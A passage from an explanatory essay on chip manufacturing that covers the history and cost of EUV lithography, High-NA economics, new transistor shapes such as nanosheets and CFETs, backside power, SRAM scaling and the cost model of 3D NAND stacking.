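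American national laboratories took up the idea, and in 1992 Intel approved $200 million for its own research. When the US Department of Energy cut the laboratories' funding a few years later, Intel organised a consortium, EUV LLC, whose members committed $250 million to the laboratories in 1997. The investment was risky, since in the same year a task force of SEMATECH, an industry research body, ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors to deep ultraviolet light, behind methods using X-rays, electrons and ions. ASML joined the consortium in 1999, but the US government kept ASML's Japanese competitors out.

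The consortium expected to have a machine ready for a chip plant in 2004. It built a working prototype, but the light source was far too weak for production and several other problems were still unsolved. Immersion lithography and multiple patterning also worked better than expected, so chipmakers could wait for EUV. In 2005 a keynote speaker predicted that no one would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended its lithography programme that year, after spending an estimated $1 billion over 14 years.

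ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006 and a preproduction machine to Samsung in 2010. By then a machine cost $120 million, up from the $15 million to $20 million that ASML and Nikon had quoted in 2001. Nikon gave up on the technology in 2011. ASML was short of money, and in 2012 it offered its largest customers shares in return for funding. VerWey puts Intel's commitment at $4 billion and those of Samsung and TSMC at $1 billion each. ASML then bought Cymer, the Californian company that made its light source, for $2.5 billion. Around 2014, ASML and TSMC engineers were still trying to print 500 wafers a day for a month, whereas recent machines print about 220 an hour.

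The first phones with EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, had forecast volume production for 2006 and later admitted that he was wrong by 13 years.

The total cost is uncertain. Works in Progress mentions estimates of more than $20 billion for the whole industry by 2014, without naming their source. The sums above total about $10 billion, though part of that was spent on shares or on buying a company, not directly on research. They also exclude ASML's own research budget, which had passed $1 billion a year by 2015, and spending by suppliers and chipmakers, so an overall figure of $20 billion is believable.

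Kinoshita had already proposed a wavelength, masks and a resist by 1989. Most of the money and the thirty years of development went into making a known design powerful and reliable enough to justify its cost.

### Photon dose and random errors

An EUV exposure uses relatively few photons, which the resolution formula does not account for because it models light as a smooth wave. *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) gives the energy of an EUV photon as 92 electronvolts, 14 times that of a 193 nm photon, so the same amount of energy contains a fourteenth as many photons. Chipmakers could compensate with a higher dose, meaning more light energy per unit of area, but Lee (2021) points out in *Quantum electrodynamical formulation of photochemical acid generation* that doses have not risen nearly as much as the energy per photon.

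Photons land at random. If a spot absorbs N of them on average, the actual number typically differs from N by √N, so the relative error is 1/√N. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, which is realistic for EUV, about 2,000 photons reach a contact hole 10 nm square. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, N is 400 and the typical error is 5%.

An error of 5% would be tolerable if there were only a few holes, but a large chip could have 100 billion in one layer. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes random counts of this kind, about 14 of them would absorb at least 30% too little light. Some of these might not open at all, and one missing contact can ruin a chip. With 193 nm light and the same absorbed energy, N would be about 5,700 and the typical error 1.3%.

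The molecules in the resist are also scattered at random, which adds to the errors. *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024) names rough line edges and missing features as the two visible results. It examines resists whose molecules have a fixed sequence of building blocks, which would make the material less random.

A higher dose reduces photon noise, but halving the error takes four times as many photons. A hole half as wide has a quarter of the area, so it needs four times the dose to absorb the same number of photons. Higher doses require longer exposures, so the machine prints fewer wafers an hour. Engineers describe a trade-off between resolution, roughness and sensitivity, in which improving any two tends to worsen the third.

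A stronger light source eases the trade-off between speed and dose, because chipmakers can use the extra light to increase either or both. In February 2026, ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*). It doubled the number of droplets to 100,000 per second and hit each three times. ASML plans to introduce such sources before 2030, and TechSpot expects them to allow more than 330 wafers an hour. According to heise online, ASML sees a clear path to 1,500 watts and no fundamental obstacle to 2,000.

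Newer resists that contain metal oxides also help, but IBM Research's *IBM demonstrates High NA EUV process capability* (2026) reports that single-exposure printing of transistor gates is approaching fundamental limits because of random noise. IBM's researchers hope to gain some margin by adjusting the light source, resist and mask together. The wavelength of EUV light would allow finer patterns than chipmakers now print. *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution* (2024) describes an experiment that reached that resolution by crossing two EUV beams, without a mask image or production optics. A chip plant has to print billions of features quickly and get nearly all of them right, so noise is likely to limit it more than wavelength does.

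### When a High-NA machine pays for itself

High-NA machines have a numerical aperture of 0.55, and engineers now call the older machines, at 0.33, Low-NA. A higher aperture means a wider cone of light. Light hits the reflective mask at an angle and reflects off to the other side, so with wider cones the incoming and outgoing light would overlap. ASML's optics therefore shrink the pattern by a factor of eight in one direction and four in the other, which narrows the cone at the mask in the direction of the overlap.

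The mask has stayed the same size, so the area it prints is only half as long. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, gives the new field as 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm² instead of 858 mm². A large GPU no longer fits, so a plant has to print it in two halves that meet along a seam, a process called stitching. Intel has aligned High-NA layers with Low-NA ones to within 0.6 nm, about one lattice constant of silicon, and concluded that stitching carries no penalty. Patel and Koch doubt that designers will accept a seam so easily and expect it to require special design rules at the very least.

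Focusing is also harder, because the depth over which the image stays sharp falls with the square of NA. It is now about 2.8 times shallower, so the resist has to be thinner to fit within it. Chen argues in *High-NA Hard Sell* that a layer less than 30 nm thick absorbs so little light that random errors get worse. This follows from the photon counts if the resist material stays the same. Metal-oxide resists withstand etching better in thin layers, and most High-NA results at the main lithography conference of 2025 used them.

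Cutress puts the price of a High-NA machine at close to $380 million, and by Patel and Koch's account this is nearly twice that of a Low-NA one. They also report cost data that IBM presented in 2025, in which one High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as one Low-NA exposure. The ratio is probably higher than the ratio of prices because smaller fields and higher doses slow the machine down. With the cost of a Low-NA exposure as the unit, the comparison looks like this:

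| Low-NA exposures replaced | Cost with Low-NA | Cost with High-NA | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 150% dearer |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 25% dearer |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 17% cheaper |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 38% cheaper |

High-NA therefore costs less when it replaces at least three Low-NA exposures. The table leaves out the etching and deposition that multiple patterning needs between exposures, and including them would favour High-NA. For one wiring layer, Intel replaced a process of more than 40 steps, including three Low-NA exposures, with one that has a single High-NA exposure and far fewer steps. IBM found that a complete four-mask Low-NA process costs 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as a single High-NA pass, compared with 1.6 times if only the exposures are counted. When High-NA replaces two exposures instead of one, Low-NA's cost advantage is smaller, and extra processing that costs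 half as much as a Low-NA exposure would cancel it. Patel and Koch still judge Low-NA to be cheaper in that case.

Few layers need three exposures. Patel and Koch count about three such layers out of roughly 100 in a chip made with Intel's next process, 14A, so the saving per chip is small. IBM also found that a single High-NA exposure may print the narrow gaps between the ends of wires poorly, whereas a Low-NA process makes them well with separate cutting masks.

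A mask measuring 6 by 12 inches instead of 6 by 6 would hold a full field again and remove the need for stitching. Intel estimates that it would also raise the machine's output by 23% to 50%. If the machine cost no more to run, a High-NA exposure would cost 1.7 to 2.0 times as much as a Low-NA exposure, so High-NA would match or beat double patterning on cost. But the 6-inch format dates from the 1980s, and suppliers would have to rebuild all the equipment that makes, cleans and handles masks. Patel and Koch compare the effort to a change of wafer size, and the industry's last attempt at such a change, to 450 mm wafers, failed.

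The threshold also depends on what Low-NA machines cost. *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) describes plans to raise their price. If a Low-NA exposure became 25% more expensive and a High-NA one did not, the ratio of High-NA to Low-NA cost per exposure would fall from 2.5 to 2. ASML is the only supplier of both machines, so it can influence this ratio by changing the price of either.

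### Intel goes first and TSMC waits

ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced on 15 July that Intel had become the first company to ship a high-volume logic chip with High-NA layers. The chips are some of Intel's Panther Lake laptop processors, made on its 18A process. At its Oregon site, Intel has qualified certain layers on both High-NA and standard EUV machines, with matching yields.

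This is good evidence that the High-NA machines are reliable enough for production, although it comes from the companies with the most to gain from saying so. It is a weak test of their resolution, because Intel designed 18A for Low-NA machines, which can easily print its tightest wiring. Cutress sees it as a chance for Intel's engineers to practice running the High-NA machine on a process that doesn't need it, before 14A makes it more useful. Intel has said that 14A could also be made without High-NA.

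In September ASML (2026) reported that Intel had processed more than a million wafers with High-NA machines. According to Amir (2026), in *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*, this is about three quarters of all wafers exposed on these machines. The million includes wafers used for machine tests and research, so the number processed to make chips for sale could be much smaller. The total is still a steep rise from the 30,000 that Intel had exposed by early 2025. Huang (2026) reports in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that ten High-NA machines are running at four customers across the industry, with three more on the way or being installed.

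TSMC, by contrast, presented a roadmap in April 2026 that includes no High-NA process through 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Kevin Zhang, its deputy co-chief operating officer, said he was amazed that TSMC's researchers kept finding ways to shrink chips without High-NA, which he called "very, very expensive".

On 8 September, ASML (2026) announced that TSMC intends to use High-NA in volume production from 2030, at first with today's masks. TSMC and ASML also started a joint effort to introduce the larger masks, with a pilot line planned by 2031 and production by 2033. Samsung is joining that effort and plans to use High-NA for memory chips by 2028. *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV* (van Gerven, 2026) calls the commitment a major shift for TSMC, which had played the technology down for years. However, the commitment does not contradict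 the April roadmap, which ended in 2029.

Some of the public argument is probably bargaining. Raaijmakers suggested in July that ASML and TSMC were negotiating through the media, with ASML citing Intel as an example and TSMC complaining about the price. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued at the time that the cost disadvantage would disappear as the machines matured. TSMC's date fits the cost figures fairly well. SemiAnalysis, which published Patel and Koch's report, estimated in 2024 that High-NA would not become cost-effective until at least 2030, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Semianalysis upholds its high-NA EUV cost-effectiveness analysis*.

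On cost alone, TSMC seems right to wait. Intel is paying to gain experience, and it has reason to, since its last decision to put off a new generation of lithography set it back by years. That experience could be quite valuable if the larger masks arrive on time or if more layers need three exposures.

The next increase in NA would improve resolution less than High-NA did. Developers are considering an NA of 0.75 or 0.85, which would print features 1.4 to 1.5 times finer than High-NA can, whereas High-NA improved on its predecessor by a factor of 1.7. The depth of focus would shrink again, roughly by half. Because EUV light has to travel in a vacuum, NA can never exceed 1, so at the same wavelength and k₁, resolution can improve on High-NA's by less than a factor of two.

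## New transistor shapes and power wiring

Printing finer lines is of little use if the smaller transistors do not switch off. In a flat transistor with a very short channel, the gate loses control of the current. Chipmakers have changed the transistor's shape twice to restore that control, first to the FinFET in 2011 and then to the nanosheet in the 2020s. They are now learning to stack transistors. In 2025 Intel began moving power wiring to the back of the wafer. Logic circuits are still getting denser, but a new node no longer comes close to doubling density, and on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking.

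### Why a short channel is hard to switch off

An off transistor blocks current with an energy barrier whose height is set by the gate. The drain's electric field also reaches into the channel. In a long channel it fades before reaching the barrier, but in a short one it lowers the barrier, and current leaks through even though the gate is off. Engineers call this drain-induced barrier lowering. With it, α, the measure of gate control that equals 1 when control is perfect, also rises, so turning the transistor off takes more gate voltage.

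A common approximation for how far the drain's field reaches is

ℓ = √(3 × t × d / n)

where t is the thickness of the silicon that the gate has to control, d is the thickness of the gate insulator (converted to the equivalent in silicon dioxide), and n is the number of sides from which the gate acts. The 3 is the ratio of silicon's dielectric constant to that of silicon dioxide. The drain's influence falls exponentially with distance measured in units of ℓ. As a rule of thumb, a gate should be at least five or six times as long as ℓ.

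For decades chipmakers shortened ℓ by making the insulator thinner. Tunnelling stopped this at an equivalent thickness of about 1 nm, so they could then shorten ℓ only by changing t or n. The table uses d = 1 nm and typical thicknesses.

| Channel | t | n | ℓ | Shortest gate (5.5 × ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 15 nm | 1 | 6.7 nm | 37 nm |
| Fin | 7 nm | 2 | 3.2 nm | 18 nm |
| Nanosheet | 5 nm | 2 | 2.7 nm | 15 nm |
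| Thinner nanosheet | 3 nm | 2 | 2.1 nm | 12 nm |

In a flat transistor, t is the depth to which the gate's field penetrates, and silicon below that depth can carry leakage. The gate covers three sides of a fin and all four sides of a sheet, but fins are tall and sheets are wide, so the gate controls the channel mainly from the two long sides and n stays close to 2.

Measurements on real devices are consistent with this. In *Complementary Field-Effect Transistor (CFET) Demonstration at 48nm Gate Pitch for Future Logic*, Liao, Yang and colleagues at TSMC tested nanosheet transistors with gates about 15 nm long. Leakage changed tenfold for every 73 to 75 mV of gate voltage, which means an α of about 1.25. Each volt on the drain lowered the threshold voltage by 45 to 50 mV. At a supply of 0.75 V, the threshold therefore falls by up to 37 mV, enough to roughly triple the leakage.

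### From fins to sheets

Intel (2026) says it introduced the FinFET in 2011. To make FinFETs, a plant etches the silicon surface into thin upright walls called fins, fills the gaps between them with oxide, removes the top of the oxide and lays the gate across the exposed fins. The hard part is etching billions of fins to the same width, because the width sets t.

Current flows along both sides of a fin, so a taller fin carries more current without taking up more area. Better gate control also let engineers keep reducing the gate pitch, so the density gain was spread over several generations. TSMC says its 7 nm process has three times the logic density of its 16 nm process, its first with fins. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech* reports a further 1.8-fold increase for N5, and TSMC reports another increase of about 1.6-fold for N3E. Together,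 these gains make N3E's logic about 8.6 times as dense as that of the 16 nm process.

By then, the fin design left little room for improvement. James explains that fins had become as tall as was useful, gates could not get shorter without losing control of the channel, and designers had already cut the number of fins per transistor to one, the minimum.

*Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025) reports that Samsung was first to ship nanosheet transistors, in 2022, but struggled with yield. Intel and TSMC followed in 2025. To make these transistors, a plant grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and etches them into strips. It hollows out the ends of the silicon-germanium layers and fills the hollows with insulating spacers, which will separate the gate from the source and drain. After growing the source and drain, it dissolves the rest of the silicon-germanium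 with a chemical that spares the silicon. The silicon sheets now hang between the source and drain, and the plant coats them on all sides with insulator and gate metal.

The growth step sets a nanosheet's thickness, which is easier to control than the width of an etched fin. Designers can also choose any sheet width, whereas they can widen a fin transistor only by adding whole fins. TSMC's N2 and Intel's 18A, each company's first process with nanosheets, are about 1.15 and 1.3 times as dense as their predecessors, respectively, but 18A also introduced backside power.

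### Fewer tracks per cell

Engineers measure the height of a standard cell in tracks, the number of wires that fit between its top and bottom edges at the tightest pitch. Intel cut its densest cells from seven tracks in Intel 3 to five in 18A.

Removing a track is difficult because the shorter cell must still fit two rows of transistors, a gap between them, and power rails along the edges. One row contains n-type transistors, which conduct when the gate voltage is high, and the other contains p-type transistors, which conduct when it is low. A shorter cell leaves less width for each transistor, so the transistors have to carry more current per unit of width, and fewer wires can cross the cell to connect them. Process engineers and circuit designers therefore work out the changes together, which the industry calls design-technology co-optimization.

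In one of TSMC's examples, some customers mix three-fin and two-fin cells to reach a certain speed. TSMC's N3X process has faster transistors, so those customers can reach the same speed with only two-fin cells and save 9% of the area. The same kind of tuning accounts for all of N2U's small gain in logic density.

### Moving power to the back

Until recently, all of a chip's wiring sat above the transistors. Power came down through every layer, and its wires left less room for signal wires in the bottom layers, where wires are thinnest. Thin wires have high resistance, so when many transistors switch at once, the voltage that reaches them drops. Engineers have to raise the supply voltage or slow the clock to allow for the worst case of this drop, which they call droop.

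To put power wires on the back of a chip, a plant first builds the transistors and signal wiring as usual. It then bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer, removes almost all the silicon from the back and lays thick power wires there. Intel's version, PowerVia, connects these wires to the transistors through tiny vertical conductors in each standard cell. TSMC's version for A16, Super Power Rail, contacts the transistors directly from behind. Jones expects TSMC's method to allow shorter cells, since Intel's vertical conductors take up room.

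Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* (2026) reports that Intel measured a peak voltage droop of more than 90 mV on Intel 3 and less than 10 mV on 18A. For scale, 90 mV is 12% of a 0.75 V supply. The smaller droop allows a 5–6% higher clock rate or up to 15% less power.

Intel says backside power reduces the area of a logic block by 6–11%, which would make the block 1.06 to 1.12 times as dense. Dividing 18A's total density gain of 1.3 by those factors leaves 1.16 to 1.22 for the nanosheets and shorter cells, close to what TSMC got from N2 without backside power. TSMC promises a density gain of 1.07 to 1.10 from N2P to A16, mostly from backside power. The two companies' figures therefore agree fairly well.

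The effect on cost is less clear. The extra layers on the back are coarse and easy to make, and without power wires in the way, the lowest signal layers on the front can have a looser pitch. Intel says the looser pitch cuts the masks for two of those layers by up to 44% and the process steps by up to 42%, "helping offset" the cost of the back, which suggests that the savings do not cover all of it. Jones hears from the industry that designers of large computing chips want backside power, but makers of phone chips do not because of its cost.

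Backside power makes chips harder to cool. In an ordinary chip, a thick slab of silicon behind the transistors spreads heat sideways and passes it to the cooler. Backside power removes that slab, so heat has to cross the front wiring and the bonding layer instead. Intel's next version, 18A-P, has a bonding layer that conducts heat about 50% better and design software that plans paths for heat. Together they reduce the temperature rise by up to 40% at 1,500 watts per square centimetre, a density that only small hot spots reach.

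### Why memory cells stopped shrinking

Processors keep the data they need most in SRAM, a fast memory built from the same transistors as the logic. Each SRAM cell has six transistors, four that form a loop holding one bit and two that connect the loop to the outside. Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* explains that the connecting transistors must be weaker than the ones holding the bit, so that reading doesn't flip it, but strong enough to overpower the loop when writing a new bit. Small transistors vary more from one to the next, and a chip with hundreds of millions of cells needs nearly every cell to stay within the narrow range where both reading and writing work.

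The densest SRAM cells built with fins already used one fin per transistor, so designers could neither make the transistors narrower nor adjust their relative strengths. Unlike logic cells, these cells also had no spare height to remove. Chen points out in *SRAM cell scaling* that a cell is two gate pitches wide and a fixed number of wiring pitches tall, and that gate pitch has levelled off. Intel 18A has a 50 nm gate pitch, so a cell with an area of 0.021 square micrometres is 100 nm wide and 210 nm tall.

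TSMC's densest SRAM cell measured 0.027 square micrometres at N7 and 0.021 at N5. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the first version of N3 reduced it by only 5% and that N3E returned it to 0.021. Early coverage of N2 gave 0.0175, but TSMC presented a figure of 0.021 in 2025. Intel's densest cell shrank from 0.024 to 0.021 with 18A, matching TSMC's. Backside power did not help shrink it. Intel's researchers found that putting the vertical conductors for backside power inside the cell would make the cell much larger.

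Even so, N2 stores about 10% more bits per square millimetre than the node before it. Nanosheets leak less relative to the current they carry when on, so 512 cells can share one read-out wire, up from a limit of 256, and LaPedus reports that the array needs less supporting circuitry. At 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, the cells fill about 80% of the array, compared with the 67.5% that Jones calculated for N7. Since they cannot fill more than 100%, shrinking the supporting circuitry can raise density by at most another 25%.

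A chip can shrink much less when its memory cells stay the same size. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Process Technology* estimated that 3 nm chips would be at most about 26% smaller than 5 nm ones, using the rule of thumb that a modern design is 70% SRAM and 30% logic. With logic 1.6 times as dense and memory cells unchanged, as on N3E, the same design shrinks by only 11%.

### TSMC's gains per node

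TSMC's announced gains are the most complete record of what recent nodes deliver. The A14 figures come from TSMC (2025), and some of those for older nodes come from Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. "Chip density" is the density of TSMC's mixed chip of logic, memory and analog circuits.

| Node | Compared with | Logic density | Chip density | Power at same speed | Volume production |
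|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | N7 | 1.8× | – | −30% | 2020 |
| N3E | N5 | 1.6× | 1.3× | −34% | 2023 |
| N2 | N3E | 1.2× (N2P) | 1.15× | −30% | late 2025 |
| A16 | N2P | – | 1.07–1.10× | −15 to −20% | 2027 (was 2026) |
| N2U | N2P | 1.02–1.03× | – | −8 to −10% | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 1.23× | 1.2× | −25 to −30% | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | 1.06× (6% less area) | – | – | 2029 |
| A12 | A16 | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | 2029 |

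Under the old pattern, each full node cut lengths to 0.7 times their previous size and doubled density. The three full nodes after N5 (N3E, N2 and A14) would therefore have raised density eightfold. Multiplied together, TSMC's figures for these nodes make density 2.4 times as high for logic and 1.8 times as high for a whole chip. Between 2020 and 2028, that is a doubling every six and a half years for logic and every nine and a half for a whole chip.

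According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC has split its roadmap and will offer phone and PC designers a new node every year, with small gains and mostly compatible design rules, while AI chip designers will get a node with backside power every two years. A16 is the first node with backside power. In April 2026, *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) still listed its mass production for the last quarter of 2026, but TSMC's own roadmap that month listed 2027. Kevin Zhang of TSMC said that the process would be ready in 2026 and that volume depended on when customers' products arrived. If his account is complete, the delay is less serious than one caused by a technical failure.

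Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 by about as much as A14 improves on N2. Zhang said the wiring on the back has to shrink along with the front for the chip to get the full benefit. Backside power therefore gives a one-time gain in density, after which engineers have to scale it along with the rest of the chip.

### Stacked transistors in the laboratory

The next transistor shape, the CFET, could bring a larger gain. It stacks the n-type transistor on top of the p-type one, or the reverse, so a cell no longer needs two rows with a gap between them. Liao and colleagues estimate that this makes circuits 1.5 to 2 times as dense at the same gate pitch. The gain falls short of 2 because the vertical connections between the two levels take up space. In *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, imec expects cells only three tracks tall.

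TSMC's method starts with a taller stack of silicon and silicon-germanium layers, with a middle layer that contains extra germanium. TSMC later replaces this layer with an insulator that separates the two transistors. It covers the upper sheets with a protective film while it grows the p-type source and drain on the lower ones, then adds more insulation and grows the n-type pair above. In the 2023 experiment, more than 90% of the transistors worked, and they carried a million times as much current when on as when off. But the team simplified the process by finishing the n-type and p-type devices on separate wafers.

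Working circuits followed in December 2025, when TSMC presented the first 101-stage CFET ring oscillator and the smallest six-transistor SRAM cell so far at a conference, according to EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025). A ring oscillator is a loop of inverters, the simplest logic gates, that flips continuously and shows how fast they switch. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, judged that TSMC had got much further than anyone expected. Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026) reports that TSMC's CFET memory cells are about 30% smaller than comparable nanosheet ones. That is a big step after several nodes without progress.

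In June 2026 Samsung showed stacked transistors with three sheets each at a gate pitch of 42 nm, tighter than in any process now in production. Intel showed inverters at 45 nm that combine CFETs with backside power and work at supply voltages from 0.3 to 1 V.

On 25 June 2026, IBM announced a different way of stacking transistors, which it calls a "nanostack". IBM takes two layers of nanosheet transistors from separate wafers and bonds them together with a very thin insulating layer in between. IBM Research's *What is a nanostack?* explains that the upper transistors are offset from the lower ones like bricks in a wall, and that each type of transistor can have the channel material that suits it best. ServeTheHome's *IBM Outlines Sub-1nm Nanostack Transistor Technology* (2026) finds the design similar to what imec calls a sequential CFET, a term IBM avoids. The sheets are about 5 nm thick,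 no thinner than in the 2 nm class, so the extra density comes from stacking.

IBM (2026) puts the density of nanostacks at nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, almost twice that of its 2021 2 nm prototype. It projects up to 50% more performance or 70% better energy efficiency. The only working circuits it describes are inverters, so the 100 billion figure is a measure of density, not the number of transistors in a working processor. The 2 nm prototype also used an early nanosheet process, and later nanosheet processes will have narrowed the gap by the time nanostacks reach the market.

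IBM (2017) reported 20 billion transistors on its 7 nm prototype chip, made about two years earlier, and 30 billion on its 5 nm one. If IBM's fingernail-sized chips have stayed the same size, the density of its prototypes has doubled about every 4.7 years since 2015, and the nanostack continues that pace without speeding it up.

IBM also reports "40 percent scaling" for SRAM, which is ambiguous. ServeTheHome takes it to mean that cells are 40% smaller, but an IBM manager describes it as 40% more on-chip memory. The second reading would make each cell 29% smaller, almost exactly the reduction TSMC reports for its CFETs.

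IBM thinks stacked transistors could reach production in as little as five years. They still need a bonding layer that conducts heat better, ways to inspect buried structures, and design software for stacked circuits. Nanosheets took five years to go from IBM's 2017 announcement to Samsung's first shipments, and eight years to TSMC's, so five years would match Samsung's pace. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC, IBM, and Samsung to present their next-gen CFET transistor innovations* cites an imec roadmap that puts widespread CFET production around 2032. Chipmakers have a reason to delay, since imec notes in *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs for adoption in the logic technology* that every new transistor shape requires huge investments in tools. A chipmaker will want to use each shape for several nodes.

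### Limits of thickness and length

Stacking does not change the gate length. By the formula for ℓ, a 10 nm gate needs a sheet about 2 nm thick. Wong and colleagues also conclude that gates under 10 nm need channels well under 5 nm. But below about 3 nm, surface scattering slows the electrons, and small errors in thickness start to matter. Confining an electron to a sheet of thickness t raises its energy in proportion to 1/t², so adding or removing one atomic layer shifts the threshold voltage by about 1 mV in a 5 nm sheet and about 14 mV in a 2 nm sheet. The 14 mV shift changes leakage by roughly half.

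Intel's experimental transistor with a 6 nm gate and 3 nm sheets shows that the rule of thumb is not a hard limit. Lammers reports that the researchers achieved this by tuning the source, the drain and their dopants. But below 10 nm, electrons begin to tunnel from source to drain, through the barrier instead of over it, and better gate control does not stop that.

Two-dimensional materials could avoid both problems. Molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide form sheets three atoms thick, with no loose bonds at the surface to scatter electrons. Their electrons also tunnel less easily than silicon's. In June 2026 imec presented n-type and p-type transistors made from the two materials, side by side on one wafer. Their contacts were 50 nm apart, and their patterns were printed by EUV in a plant for 300 mm wafers.

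The materials are far from ready for products. High-quality films often need growth temperatures above 800 °C, so researchers usually grow them elsewhere and transfer them to the wafer, which damages the films. There is no reliable way to add dopants, contacts have too much resistance at low voltage, and p-type transistors lag behind n-type ones. Gate control is also currently worse than in silicon, although the materials should allow it to be better. TSMC's recent devices need more than 100 mV of gate voltage to change leakage tenfold. With a threshold of 300 mV, a device that needs 100 mV per tenfold change cuts leakage by a factor of 1,000, while a silicon nanosheet that needs 75 mV cuts it by 10,000.

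A perfect two-dimensional channel would also shrink only part of the transistor. In TSMC's 2023 CFET, the gate takes up 15 nm of the 48 nm pitch, and the contact and spacers take up the rest. Shortening the gate to 5 nm would reduce the pitch to 38 nm and increase density by a factor of 1.26, about as much as TSMC expects from the single step from N2 to A14.

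## Stacking chips and memory layers

Chipmakers can also raise density by building upwards. Makers of NAND flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, deposit hundreds of layers and etch holes for the memory cells through all of them in one pass. Makers of AI processors bond finished chips together. Researchers are trying to build new transistor layers directly on top of finished circuits, an approach called monolithic 3D. So far only flash makers have made each bit much cheaper by stacking, because they can add a layer without printing a separate pattern for it.

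### Etching hundreds of memory layers at once

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra film between its gate and its channel. The film traps electrons and holds them for years without power. The trapped charge shifts the threshold voltage, so a circuit can read the cell by finding the gate voltage at which it starts to conduct. A cell with eight distinguishable levels of charge stores three bits, and one with 16 levels stores four.

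Until about 2013, flash memory makers increased density by shrinking memory cells laid out in a single layer. Kioxia's *What is the 3D Flash Memory “BiCS FLASH™”?* explains that closely packed cells caused unintended currents, and that small cells held so few electrons that even slight leaks affected the data. Printing smaller cells also became too costly. In a keynote at Flash Memory Summit (2013), Samsung called future shrinks "prohibitively expensive".

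Stacking flat cells one layer at a time would not have helped, because each layer would have needed its own lithography. In 2007 Toshiba, whose memory business is now Kioxia, proposed a process in *Bit Cost Scalable Technology with Punch and Plug Process* that uses the same number of critical lithography steps however many layers the stack has. The manufacturer deposits alternating plates of conductor and insulator, then etches holes down through the whole stack. It lines each hole with the charge-trapping film and a thin tube of silicon. Wherever the tube passes through a conducting plate, the plate acts as a gate and the crossing forms a memory cell.

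Samsung was first to sell such chips. It said its 24-layer chip stored 128 gigabits (Gb) and had more than 2 billion holes. Andrew Walker calculated in 3D InCites (2014) that each cell measured about 155 by 260 nm, or 40,300 square nanometres. That was 30 times the area of a cell in Micron's 16 nm flat memory. Immersion lithography can print such widely spaced holes in a single exposure, while 16 nm lines need multiple patterning. Larger cells also hold more electrons. Samsung rated the chip at 35,000 write-erase cycles, compared with 10,000 to 18,000 for its flat memory.

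Dividing 40,300 square nanometres by 24 layers and two bits per cell gives 840 square nanometres of chip area per bit, still more than the 660 for Micron's flat cells. Walker called the chip "not a realistic foundation for the future", because reaching a terabit would take 192 layers and the current through such a long string of cells would be tiny. Chipmakers passed 192 layers within about eight years.

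The table shows how density has grown since then. The figures come from Samsung, Flash Memory Summit (2015), *KVNAND* (2025), Clarke's report *3D-NAND flash explores beyond 300 layers at VLSI Symposium*, Tom's Hardware's *Kioxia and Sandisk demonstrate the world's highest-density 3D NAND flash* and Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026).

| Year | Maker | Layers | Bits per cell | Gb per mm² |
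|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Samsung | 24 | 2 | 0.96 |
| 2015 | Samsung | 32 | 3 | 1.87 |
| about 2021 | YMTC | 128 | 3 | 8.5 |
| 2023 | Kioxia | 210 | 3 | 17 |
| 2026 | Samsung | over 400 | 3 | 28 |
| 2026 | Kioxia and Sandisk | 332 | 3 | 29 |
| 2026 | Kioxia and Sandisk | 332 | 4 | 37.6 |

The densest flat memory in 2015 stored 1.28 Gb per square millimetre. Since then, the density of chips with three bits per cell has risen 15.5-fold, while their number of layers has risen about tenfold. The remaining factor of 1.5 came from tighter layouts and from moving the control circuits off the memory's floor area. The cells are still large. In the 37.6 Gb chip, each takes up about 35,000 square nanometres of its layer, 27 times the area of Micron's flat cell.

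### Why the cost per bit fell, and why the gains are shrinking

Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) describe large yearly cost reductions in NAND at a time when progress in logic and in DRAM, the main working memory of computers, had become very slow. They attribute the reductions to the shift from lithography to deposition and etching. In a simple model of this effect, F is the cost of everything that does not depend on the number of layers, such as the control circuits and the pattern of holes, and c is the cost of adding one layer. A stack of n layers costs F + cn, so the cost per layer, and therefore per bit, is F/n + c.

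If, for example, F equals the cost of 100 layers, going from 24 layers to 300 cuts the cost per bit by 74%, but going from 300 to 600 cuts it by only 12.5%. After that, makers have to reduce c to lower the cost per bit much further.

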